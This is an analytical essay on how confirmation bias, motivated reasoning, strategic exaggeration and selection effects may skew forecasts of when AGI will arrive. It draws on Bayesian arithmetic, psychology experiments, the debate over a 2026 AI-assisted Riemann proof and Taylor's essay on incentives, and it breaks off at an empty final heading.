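# Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning in judgments about when AGI will arrive

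## What it means to weigh evidence about AGI fairly

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Company leaders, investors, researchers and officials disagree widely about when it will arrive, and they act on their beliefs before anyone can check them. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, judge or remember evidence in ways that unduly favour a belief already held. If it shapes beliefs about AGI, companies may be spending too much on AGI or governments may be preparing too late, depending on whether the bias favours early or late arrival dates.

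People can interpret the same AI result very differently, as a recent mathematical proof showed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). People then disagreed about what the proof meant.

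In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the result amazing but denied that it showed AGI had arrived. He argued that an exceptional mathematician had steered the work for months and that the method relied on formal checking, which is easy in mathematics but hard in medicine or business. He compared it to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do little else. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, published the same day, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) took the proof as a sign that AI may be good enough at AI research to start improving itself within months, reasoning that skill at mathematics has much in common with skill at building AI.

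Marcus and Häggström could both be right, since AGI can be absent today and still be close. They disagree about whether ability in mathematics carries over to other work. Williams set out both possibilities and concluded that nobody knows. Marcus and Häggström are commentators, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how an executive or a minister reasons, but it does show how differently people can interpret one verified result.

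### Who decides, and on what evidence

A person's AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI will arrive. Someone might give it a 30% chance by the end of 2030, 50% by 2036 and 10% of never happening, though people often give only the median year, here 2036. An AI laboratory leader's timeline affects how much computing power to buy and how much safety work to finish before the next model. Timelines also affect which problems researchers choose, since a ten-year project makes little sense to someone who expects AGI in three years. Investors need to estimate when they might get their money back, and officials need to know how long they have to write rules and prepare for lost jobs or new weapons.

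Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The definition alone makes a large difference. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two people who quote different years may therefore be forecasting different things. But definitions don't explain every disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

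The data on AI progress are ambiguous enough to allow biased readings. The best models often score near the maximum on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within two years of a test's release. That could reflect fast progress, but it could also reflect test questions leaking into the training data, which researchers have documented for many widely used tests. The evaluation organisation METR tries to get closer to real work by measuring an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate, above an already exponential trend. A reader who expects AGI soon will focus on the trend, while a doubter will question how useful an AI that fails half the time would be to an employer.

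Financial evidence is just as ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as a real signal because investors lose money if they are wrong. Marcus argues that the same industry's profits are too small to justify the investment and that its systems are too untrustworthy for many uses. Such deployment failures are evidence against early AGI, but slow adoption is weaker evidence than it looks. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, even though electric motors worked.

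Evidence about research speed, meaning how much AI accelerates the making of better AI, can become outdated while people are still arguing about it. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to make experienced open-source programmers slightly slower. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) recounts in *Science and speculation* that when METR turned to late-2025 tools, the design broke down because participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on, for fear of having to do their normal work without AI. Anyone who still cites the first result as a description of current tools is treating old evidence as new. But the breakdown isn't a measurement of a speed-up, since programmers can like a tool that doesn't save them time.

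### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory gives a standard for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It needs two quantities. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should change nothing. Bayes' rule then says:

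odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43.

The quarrel over the Riemann proof fits this form. One claim the proof might support is that AI will be able to do AI research by itself within a year. If Marcus is right, a proof of this kind is about as likely in a world where AI excels only at what a computer can check as in a world where AI is about to excel at everything, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Häggström thinks the proof is much more likely in the second world, so for him the ratio is large. He also reports a reply that would shrink it, that the problem may just have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of AI, granted the point and added that finding far more efficient AI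 algorithms might then be easier than expected too.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by a set date, and two results come in. The first favours AGI by that date with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the second counts against it with a ratio of 1/2. The first result raises a fair reader's odds from 0.43 to 0.86, which is a probability of 46%. The second cancels the first, returning the odds to 0.43 and the probability to 30%.

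A biased reader might accept favourable evidence in full and discount unfavourable evidence. One way to model this is to halve the logarithm of every unfavourable ratio, which is the same as taking its square root, so that 1/2 counts as about 0.71. This reader's probability also rises to 46% but then falls only to 38%. Each further balanced pair multiplies the odds by another 1.41. After three pairs the reader thinks AGI by that date is more likely than not, and after ten the probability is 93%, even though the evidence as a whole favours neither side.

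| How the reader treats the evidence | After the favourable result | After the first pair | After ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts both results in full | 46% | 30% | 30% |
| Halves the logarithm of unfavourable ratios | 46% | 38% | 93% |
| Halves the logarithm of favourable ratios | 38% | 23% | 1% |
| Halves both logarithms | 38% | 30% | 30% |

The arithmetic works the same way in the other direction, so a sceptic who discounts the favourable results to the same degree falls to about 1% on the same evidence. The reader in the last row underreacts equally to all the evidence, which is a fault but does not push the belief either way over time.

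Multiplying the ratios is valid only when each result adds something new. Ten articles about one proof should count as one result, and two benchmarks that test the same skill should count for less than two that test different skills. The reader who climbs from 30% to 93% started out thinking AGI by the set date was improbable, so loyalty to that belief would pull the estimate down. The upward bias must come from something else, such as a hope or a financial stake.

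Nobody can look up the likelihood ratio of a benchmark score, so people have to estimate it, and two honest people can reach different estimates. One person's estimate is therefore poor evidence of bias. Better evidence is a double standard, where someone judges the same kind of study, with the same flaws, more harshly when its conclusion is unwelcome.

Even people who agree on the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence can still disagree about the conclusion because their priors differ. If one person starts at 5% and another at 50%, a result with a ratio of 2 takes them to about 10% and 67%. A ratio of 1,000 would take them to 98% and 99.9%, so they would nearly agree. Cotra thinks science is valuable because people can agree on where the "giant likelihood ratios" lie, even though they will never agree on subtle questions of priors. She worries that AI changes much faster than researchers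 can establish such results.

### Bias, exaggeration, selection and error

A skewed timeline can have several causes, and they call for different remedies. The essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* treats confirmation bias as the general effect and motivated reasoning as one of its causes. Motivated reasoning means unconsciously reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to be true. The essay argues that reaching a correct answer feels rewarding, but so does reaching an answer that one likes or that one's colleagues share, and people confuse the two rewards. This can favour pessimistic conclusions as well as optimistic ones, because a person may be attached to a bright future or to a reputation for being farsighted enough to face the prospect of doom. Confirmation bias can also arise without any such wish, for instance when people notice whatever fits an idea they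 already have.

Strategic exaggeration is deliberate, so training in better reasoning would not correct it. A chief executive who privately gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 30%, but tells investors 60%, may have weighed the evidence well and knows the two figures differ. To investors, the exaggerated forecast can sound the same as a sincere one. People can also mislead others through bets. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies may have reason to distort the prices on prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, to influence what others believe about timelines.

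A selection effect skews a group's opinions because of who joined it, even if every member reasons well. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 graduates give early AGI a 60% chance and the other 800 give it 10%, for an average of 20%. If half of the first 200 go to work on AI and only one in twenty of the rest do, the average among those who joined is 46%, even though nobody changed their mind. Surveys of AI researchers may therefore over-represent people who were optimistic about the field to begin with, and surveys of professional critics may likewise over-represent people who were already skeptical.

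An error, however large, is not a sign of bias if it has no connection to what the person believes or wants. Marcus and Häggström, who hold opposite views, both wrote that the Riemann proof ran to 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's announcement. A day later Alpöge said the number had been a joke, and Landymore gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Both writers made the mistake because they trusted the same source.

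### What a missed forecast can show

Whether forecasters turned out to be right doesn't settle whether they were biased. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised most forecasters. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, a set of famous mathematical problems. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, had told the Forecasting Research Institute there was a 10% probability that another of these problems would be solved by the end of the year.

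But events with a probability of 10% happen about one time in ten. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis favours a forecaster who gave it 40% over one who gave it 10% by a factor of four, though it doesn't show whether the lower number came from bias, thin information or bad luck. Some misses also happen because forecasts are out of date. The central estimate on the public forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many users there don't keep their numbers up to date. A long run of misses in one direction would be stronger evidence of bias, but a shared mistake about how AI develops could also produce one.

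A correct prediction doesn't prove that the forecaster weighed the evidence fairly. Someone who predicts every year that AGI is two years away will eventually be right if AGI ever arrives. Marcus notes that he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. Häggström recalls that in the same year Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. The first prediction looks good and the second looks bad, but we can't tell from either how evenly Marcus weighed the evidence when he made it.

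There are three views on why people disagree about AGI timelines. One is that people whose income, funding or standing depends on AI have an incentive to believe in early AGI, so they give too much weight to signs that AGI is close. The opposite view is that people are biased towards dismissing rapid progress, because they keep expecting the world to stay roughly as it is and explain away results that suggest otherwise. The third is that much of the disagreement doesn't require bias, since careful people with different priors, definitions and trusted sources can read the same evidence and reach estimates decades apart.

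## What experiments show about favouring evidence that fits a belief

Bias could distort beliefs about AGI when people choose a hypothesis, look for evidence, judge what they find or later remember it. Psychologists have tested all of these steps, mostly on students and online volunteers, and mostly with puzzles or political questions such as gun control. There appear to be no experiments on AI executives, so any estimate of the effect's size among people who build or fund AI has to rely on studies of other people.

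### Choosing and testing a hypothesis

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it. They proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed the rule. His rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students suspected a narrower rule, such as numbers going up in twos, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12, which fitted both rules, so Wason always said yes. Six students were right the first time they announced a rule, after eight sets on average. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, after fewer than four sets on average. After Wason told a student that a rule was wrong, the student's next set still fitted that rule more than half of the time.

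Wason saw this as a failure to look for disconfirming evidence. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that people are following a positive test strategy, which means checking cases where they expect the hypothesis to hold. This is often a sensible way to find mistakes. If the true rule had been "three even numbers", a student who suspected "going up in twos" would have been told no after trying 1, 3, 5. But Wason's rule was so broad that every example of the narrower guess also satisfied it, so positive tests could never expose the error. When a guess is too broad, only positive tests can expose the error.

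The same logic applies to hypotheses about AI. Someone who thinks AI can already do any office job will find out if that's wrong by giving it office jobs. A sceptic who agrees with Marcus that AI excels only where a computer can check the answer has to test that view on work no computer can check, not on more mathematics. Either person can go wrong by picking a convenient test, even without any wish to protect a belief.

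In Wason's other famous puzzle, he laid out four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which ones people must turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. They must turn over the vowel and the odd number, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. More than 90% of his participants got it wrong, according to Nautilus. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* cites a meta-analysis of 228 such experiments, in which 89% of people chose the "confirming" card and about 25% the disconfirming one, and calls this a massive demonstration of confirmation bias. However, the 89% almost certainly refers to the vowel card, and turning over the vowel is a proper test. The mistake is leaving the odd number unturned, which is a failure of logic that may have little to do with defending a belief.

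The choice of hypothesis can matter even more when a question has many parts. The same essay compares two estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a disaster and put the risk at about 5%. Nate Soares listed three conditions that must all hold for a good outcome and put the risk above 90%. Invented numbers show how middling guesses can lead to such opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome requires every condition to hold. If each of the six steps has a 60% chance, the risk of disaster is about 5%. If each of the three conditions has a 45% chance, a good outcome has about a 9% chance and disaster about 91%. The essay's author looked for experiments that measure how much such framing biases people and found none close enough to use.

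### Seeking evidence

In a typical study of selective exposure, people state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles, half of which support their view. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 300 conditions from such studies. They found a moderate preference for supporting information, with an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations, which they convert to an odds ratio of 1.92.

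That odds ratio can make the preference sound larger than it is. For someone who picks half of the articles on a balanced list, it means picking about 58% of the supporting ones and 42% of the opposing ones. The preference was stronger on issues tied to people's values (0.51) than on other issues (0.24). It was also stronger among people with little confidence in their view (0.45) than among confident people (0.23), perhaps because people who doubt that they can answer a challenge have more reason to avoid it.

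When opposing information was more useful for the task at hand, for example because people expected to debate the issue, the preference reversed to −0.39. This reversal rests on only 11 conditions, but it shows that people can seek unwelcome evidence when they need it. The preference was no weaker, however, on issues with practical consequences for the participant than on issues without them.

### Judging evidence

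In a well-known 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford undergraduates with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The researchers varied which research method went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than that of the other study. Opponents rated the study that found no deterrence 1.8 points higher.

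Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 online participants in 2014 and found gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points. The double standard appeared in two quite different groups, 35 years apart. This doesn't by itself prove that the participants reasoned badly, since someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to distrust a study that contradicts it.

Lord and colleagues also reported that both sides came away more convinced of their original views, which is called attitude polarisation. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the students themselves reported how far their views had changed and no comparison group saw a different mix of evidence. People can consider a study weak and still move slightly towards its conclusion. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, supporters and opponents both shifted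 their views in the direction of the evidence they received.

In the original study, both groups first read only a short summary of each finding, and both shifted towards whatever it reported. They moved apart after reading the details and criticisms, which probably gave them reasons to reject the study they disliked. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence happens but is infrequent. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that unbiased people could polarise too.

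Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found polarisation when they measured students' opinions before and after the tasks. Their two experiments, with 126 and 136 politics students, used real campaign material about gun control and affirmative action. In one task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with the group that had made it. They were told to be even-handed so that they could explain the issue to other students. The politically knowledgeable students still took 70–75% of their arguments from groups on their own side. For instance, knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened about six arguments from the gun lobby or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

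In another task the students rated four arguments for a policy and four against. Those with strong feelings or more political knowledge rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent 25–50% longer reading opposing ones. When some of them wrote down their thoughts, they mostly accepted the arguments for their side and criticised the others. Among the most knowledgeable third, attitudes to affirmative action were about 27% more extreme after the rating task. Students who had judged the arguments more evenly showed no significant polarisation. The students with the least knowledge or the weakest feelings showed little or no bias in their ratings, so an average across all the students understates the bias of committed people.

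The backfire effect, the idea that correcting people's political misperceptions tends to make them believe the false claim more strongly, has fared badly when tested. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found no general effect of this kind. The essay on AI risk theory describes backfire as real but rare, and oddly specific to claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

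The other claim is that people who are good with numbers are more biased because they use their skill to defend their side. *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* quotes Dan Kahan's summary of the original result, in which the most numerate participants read data on gun laws more accurately only when the data supported their politics. According to the essay on AI risk theory, later studies failed to replicate this extra bias, but they didn't find that intelligence or knowledge usually protects people either. Taber and Lodge's result is about political knowledge, not skill with numbers, and comes from students at one university. Technical ability is therefore no good reason to expect an AI researcher to be more or less biased than other people.

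### Remembering evidence

Evidence on memory is thinner and less consistent. The essay's author, who says he looked less deeply into this literature, reports that people remember arguments they agree with about 10% better than opposing ones in some studies, no better in others, and worse in some cases. These studies usually prompt people to recall arguments they have seen. They don't measure which arguments come to mind unprompted, which matters more when someone thinks about AGI over months or years. Remembering an opposing argument also doesn't guarantee that people will judge it fairly, since they may remember the most irritating version instead of the best one.

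Some bias appears only over time, so an experiment that ends after an hour would miss it. Florian Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on how well they had done in an intelligence test. Good feedback had a lasting effect on how well they thought they had done. Bad feedback changed their beliefs at first, but the effect faded within a month, and people recalled the bad feedback less accurately.

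### Good news and bad news

People may also treat news differently depending on whether they want it to be true. This matters for AGI because a founder or investor may hope for an early date without firmly expecting it. David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) ranked students on intelligence and attractiveness, then told each one whether they ranked above or below other randomly chosen participants. The students responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires but gave too little weight to bad news. Markus Möbius and colleagues (2022) asked students how likely they were to be in the top half on a quiz and gave them signals that were right 75% of the time. The students adjusted their estimates too little after either kind of signal, and less after a bad one than a good one.

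Later experiments did not consistently find this pattern. Seda Ertac (2011) found that people gave more weight to bad news about their performance. Alexander Coutts (2019) compared questions about participants' ability, their earnings and matters in which they had no stake. Departures from Bayes' rule were similar in all three cases, so he warned against treating them as signs of wishful thinking. Kai Barron (2021) paid participants according to which of two possibilities was true, and found no difference between their responses to good and bad financial news.

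These studies suggest that people favour beliefs that suit them in some settings, perhaps mainly where self-image is involved, but experimenters can't yet reliably predict when this will happen. The studies don't support a general rule that people believe what would make them richer. A founder's belief about AGI involves both money and self-image, often over many years, while the experiments involve small sums and last a single sitting.

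### How misreading adds up over time

The earlier example of a reader who went from 30% to 93% assumed a bias that always pushed in one direction. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) presents a mathematical model in which the direction depends on what the person already thinks. A person starts with no preference between two hypotheses, one of which is true. Signals arrive one at a time, each pointing to the true hypothesis with a fixed probability above one half. Once the person leans towards one hypothesis, they misread a signal against it as a signal for it with probability *q*. They don't know they are doing this, so they apply Bayes' rule as if they had read every signal correctly.

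Suppose signals are right 60% of the time and *q* is 0.5. Someone who leans towards the false hypothesis receives signals that favour it 40% of the time. They also misread half of the other 60%, so they see support in 40% + 30% = 70% of all signals. In general, if signals are right with probability *p*, this person sees support in a fraction (1 − *p*) + *pq* of them. The evidence misleads on balance when this fraction exceeds one half, which happens when:

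*q* > 1 − 1/(2*p*)

If signals are right 60% of the time (*p* = 0.6), the threshold is about 0.17, so misreading about one contrary signal in six is enough. The threshold is higher when the evidence is clearer. If signals are right 90% of the time, the person has to misread about 44% of the contrary ones.

| Chance of misreading a contrary signal (*q*) | Signals that seem to support a false belief | Signals that seem to support a true belief | Chance of ending up almost certain of the false hypothesis |
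|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 64% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 72% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 80% | 34% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The last column shows what the model implies for a person who keeps receiving signals forever. When *q* is below the threshold, the person eventually comes to believe the truth, but above it, a few misleading signals at the start can create a lean that later evidence never corrects. If *q* is 1, the first signal alone determines what the person ends up believing, and that signal is wrong 40% of the time.

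Rabin and Schrag also show that such a person is overconfident and may even hold a belief that is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose *q* is 0.5 again and the person perceives six signals for a hypothesis and then three against. The person takes these at face value and gives the hypothesis odds of 1.5³, or a probability of 77%. An observer who knew about the bias would count the first favourable signal in full, since the person had no lean yet, but would give the other five a likelihood ratio of only 8/7 each. The observer would count the three unfavourable signals in full, because in this model people misread signals only in favour of their lean. The observer would therefore put the probability at 46%.

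Because people favour evidence that fits what they already believe, the same bias can make two people certain of opposite conclusions. Someone who entered AI during years of failed promises could stay too doubtful, and someone who entered during a boom could stay too hopeful.

How well the model describes beliefs about AGI depends on *q*, which nobody has measured for those beliefs. Treating *q* as fixed is a simplification, because some evidence is much easier to explain away than other evidence. A person can dismiss a benchmark score as the result of leaked test questions, but would struggle to dismiss an AI that had run a profitable company for a year without help. The people in the model also never discover that they misread evidence, whereas real people have colleagues and rivals who may tell them.

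### Whether biases at different stages multiply

The AI risk essay argues that measured effects understate the problem because bias enters at several stages and each stage feeds the next. Someone who mostly reads articles they agree with, judges them generously and then remembers them best should end up further from the truth than any one of these habits alone would take them. The essay adds that we also pick up biases from other people, since we choose which experts to trust and then adopt some of their choices.

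He turns this into an estimate by giving each bias a factor and multiplying the factors as though they were likelihood ratios. For a "typical thinker" the factors are 1.25 for choosing a framing, 1.9 for selecting evidence, 1.12 for judging it and 1.1 for remembering it, followed by a similar set for social influence. The product is about 9, which he reduces to 6.6 because the biases won't always push the same way. He concludes that confidence in a belief would rise from the 50% it deserves to 86%. The figure is 58% for a very careful person and 97% for a motivated person in an echo chamber. He stresses that the numbers are very rough and invites readers to replace them.

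The general argument is plausible, but the multiplication is hard to justify. Only three of the eight factors for the typical thinker come from measurements. He calls the framing factor a "pure wild guess", and the social factors come from assuming that other people roughly double each bias. The three measured factors multiply to 2.3, which raises 50% to 70%. Also setting the factor for selecting evidence to 1.39, the ratio of 58% to 42% worked out above, lowers the result to 63%.

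Rating an agreeable study 12% higher doesn't mean treating its evidence as 1.12 times stronger. No single factor can describe the effect of choosing agreeable articles either, because that effect grows with the number of articles. Suppose each article is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for or against a belief, and 58% of the articles a reader chooses support it. The excess of supporting articles multiplies the reader's odds by about 1.3 after four articles, 1.9 after ten and 14 after forty. The real effect could be much smaller, because articles often repeat one another and a reader who knows that the selection was one-sided can allow for that.

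Some of the stages also overlap. When Taber and Lodge's students judged an argument against their view, they partly did so by recalling facts that contradicted it. A measurement of biased judgment therefore already includes some biased memory, and multiplying the two counts that part twice. It would be better to measure the whole process, from choosing evidence to final belief. The polarisation studies come closest, and they find that people usually don't become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but they are too short to rule out bias compounding slowly over years.

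The essay also cites large gaps between political groups, such as the 57-point gap between Republicans and Democrats over whether the 2020 presidential election was stolen. Such gaps show that something in the whole process has a large effect, but not how much of it comes from biased reasoning and how much from hearing different things from trusted sources. Repeated misreading at a single stage, as in Rabin and Schrag's model, could produce a large effect without any multiplication across stages.

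### From students to experts

About 84% of the conditions that Hart and colleagues combined used university students. The preference for supporting information was 0.35 among them and 0.66 in samples that were not made up entirely of students. Student samples may therefore understate the bias, but the larger figure comes from just 13 conditions, which may also have differed in other ways. By topic, the preference was 0.46 for politics but only 0.20 for business and organisational questions, such as whether to extend a manager's contract. AGI is a business question for some people and close to a political or moral identity for others, and the same person might treat evidence about it quite differently at work and in a public argument.

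Some evidence comes from equity analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for a living. Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021), in *First Impression Bias*, found that if a company had done especially well in the year before an analyst began to follow it, that analyst's later forecasts tended to be too optimistic. If the company had done especially badly, they tended to be too pessimistic. First impressions affected their forecasts even though the analysts were experienced and others could check their forecasts within months. The study used records of real forecasts instead of an experiment, so the cause of the pattern is less certain, but its subjects resemble AI investors much more than psychology students do.

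Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) concluded that experts develop reliable intuitions when their field has stable patterns and they get enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters meet these conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. An AI engineer quickly learns whether a training run worked, and may have excellent judgment about that. But an engineer who forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2035 gets no such feedback for years, so being good at building AI doesn't guarantee being good at predicting when AGI will arrive.

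## The view that incentives inflate belief in early AGI

Many of the best-known AGI forecasts come from people who run AI companies, and they benefit when others expect AGI soon. Investors value a distant profit less than a near one. If an investor wants a return of 20% a year, a payoff of $100 million in ten years is worth about $16 million today, while the same payoff in three years is worth about $58 million. A founder who convinces the investor that AGI is three years away instead of ten can ask for about 3.6 times as much money. An early date also helps with hiring, since an engineer who expects AGI in three years has little reason to spend five years on a doctorate before joining.

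People who hold this view think that such rewards shape what executives believe as well as what they say, and that the belief then spreads to investors and officials. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology leaders as "prophets" who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

### Taylor's argument

Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, set out a detailed version of the argument in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argues that someone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth that much, and that an AI project is worth more if its goal is within reach. Her example is the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union put 1.3 billion euros into the project, but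 it had not produced a simulated brain by 2019. She adds that fear of a rival leads funders to spend more, as in the American missile-gap scare and the reaction to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

Taylor also describes an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Some readers defended the secrecy, arguing that if a researcher thinks combining two existing technologies would produce AGI, saying so publicly invites someone to try it. Another reader pointed out that the researcher could still publish a probability distribution and say roughly how much of it rests on private reasons. Outsiders could then score the forecast later, although they still couldn't judge the likelihood ratio of the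 hidden evidence.

Finally, Taylor argues that if critics must offer a solution before anyone will listen, every criticism that gets a hearing comes with a new proposal for reaching AGI. The public, on this argument, never hears the simpler claim that nobody knows how to build it. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of his day as inadequate. AI researchers derided him, and he recalled that colleagues at MIT dared not be seen having lunch with him. Taylor sees something similar in the replies to Marcus, who in 2018 repeated his old criticisms of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Zachary Lipton, a professor of AI, asked where Marcus's concrete solutions were. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, answered that he and others were at least trying to do something about the problem. A scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told Marcus to make his case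 at a research conference and not in the *New Yorker*.

The Dreyfus example fits Taylor's argument better than the Marcus example does. Dreyfus's opponents wrongly thought AGI was close, but most of Marcus's critics didn't think it was. Lipton told Taylor that he was considerably more sceptical about early AGI than Marcus was, and LeCun had often said in public that truly intelligent machines were very far off. Taylor answers that such rules protect belief in early AGI even when the people who enforce them don't share it. That may be right, but experts in many fields tell critics to go through the proper channels, so a rude reply to Marcus is weak evidence of a bias about when AGI will arrive.

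Taylor ends by citing a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, though she doesn't say how the survey defined AGI. She accepts that AGI may come early. She doesn't think most of the people involved are consciously lying, and by "scam" she mainly means motivated reasoning.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, objected at the time that "scam" and "lie" accuse people of deceit, when Taylor was describing honest reports of biased reasoning. Taylor replied that Bernie Madoff's pyramid scheme worked the same way regardless of how much he admitted to himself. Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about dates. But most of the people he knew who argued for early AGI worked for nonprofits, and many of the people Taylor criticised were professors. He didn't see why bias in industry should count against arguments from outside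 it.

### What an incentive can tell us

Alexander also thought that someone could write an equally persuasive essay "proving" a bias towards late AGI, and other readers sketched one. In 2019 many AI researchers saw late dates as scientific and early dates as hype. Some remembered the AI winters, when funding fell sharply after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and feared another. Researchers could also attract money without raising awkward questions about safety by saying that AGI was far away but narrower AI would transform business.

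Taylor answered that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying, and that courts learn something from hearing each side make its case. This is fair, but her essay collects only examples that support her view, and nobody has counted the counterexamples. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. Such a survey would at least show where the social pressure lies.

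Proof that people have an incentive to predict early AGI wouldn't show when AGI will arrive. Suppose an executive would publicly predict early AGI with a probability of 90% if it were coming early, and 80% if it weren't. The prediction has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, so it should raise a listener's probability of early AGI from 30% to about 33%. If a disinterested expert would make the same prediction with probabilities of 60% and 20%, the ratio is 3 and the listener's probability should rise from 30% to 56%. The incentive makes the executive's optimism nearly worthless as evidence for early AGI, but doesn't make it evidence for a late date. An executive who says AGI is far off provides stronger evidence, because the statement goes against the incentive. With the same invented numbers, that statement has a ratio of 1/2 and should lower the listener's probability from 30% to 18%.

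One reader of Taylor's essay wrote six years later that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The reader said that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that others underrated it.

### Optimists who choose to work on AI

A selection effect could also make researchers' forecasts too early. *Selection bias from optimistic experts* by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, argues that optimists are more likely to go into AI and, within AI, to work on AGI.

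The analysis tests this on public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers in turn gave dates several decades earlier than people outside the field did. The samples were small, and the statements made since 2000 came from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others.

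AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection effect, because expertise could explain some or all of the difference. People who work on AGI may know something that others don't.

The skew matters most when the optimistic group supplies most of the forecasts. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular. Suppose AGI researchers' average date is 20 years earlier than other AI researchers', entirely because of selection. Pooling 13 statements from the first group with 16 from the second would make the average about nine years earlier than the second group's alone. Surveying the same number of people again wouldn't remove this bias if they came from the same groups in the same proportions.

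The data predate large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, so "two decades" is a poor estimate of the skew today. The skew may still run in the same direction, because people who work at AI companies chose their careers, and often hold shares, on the assumption that AI will matter soon.

### Executives' forecasts and what happened

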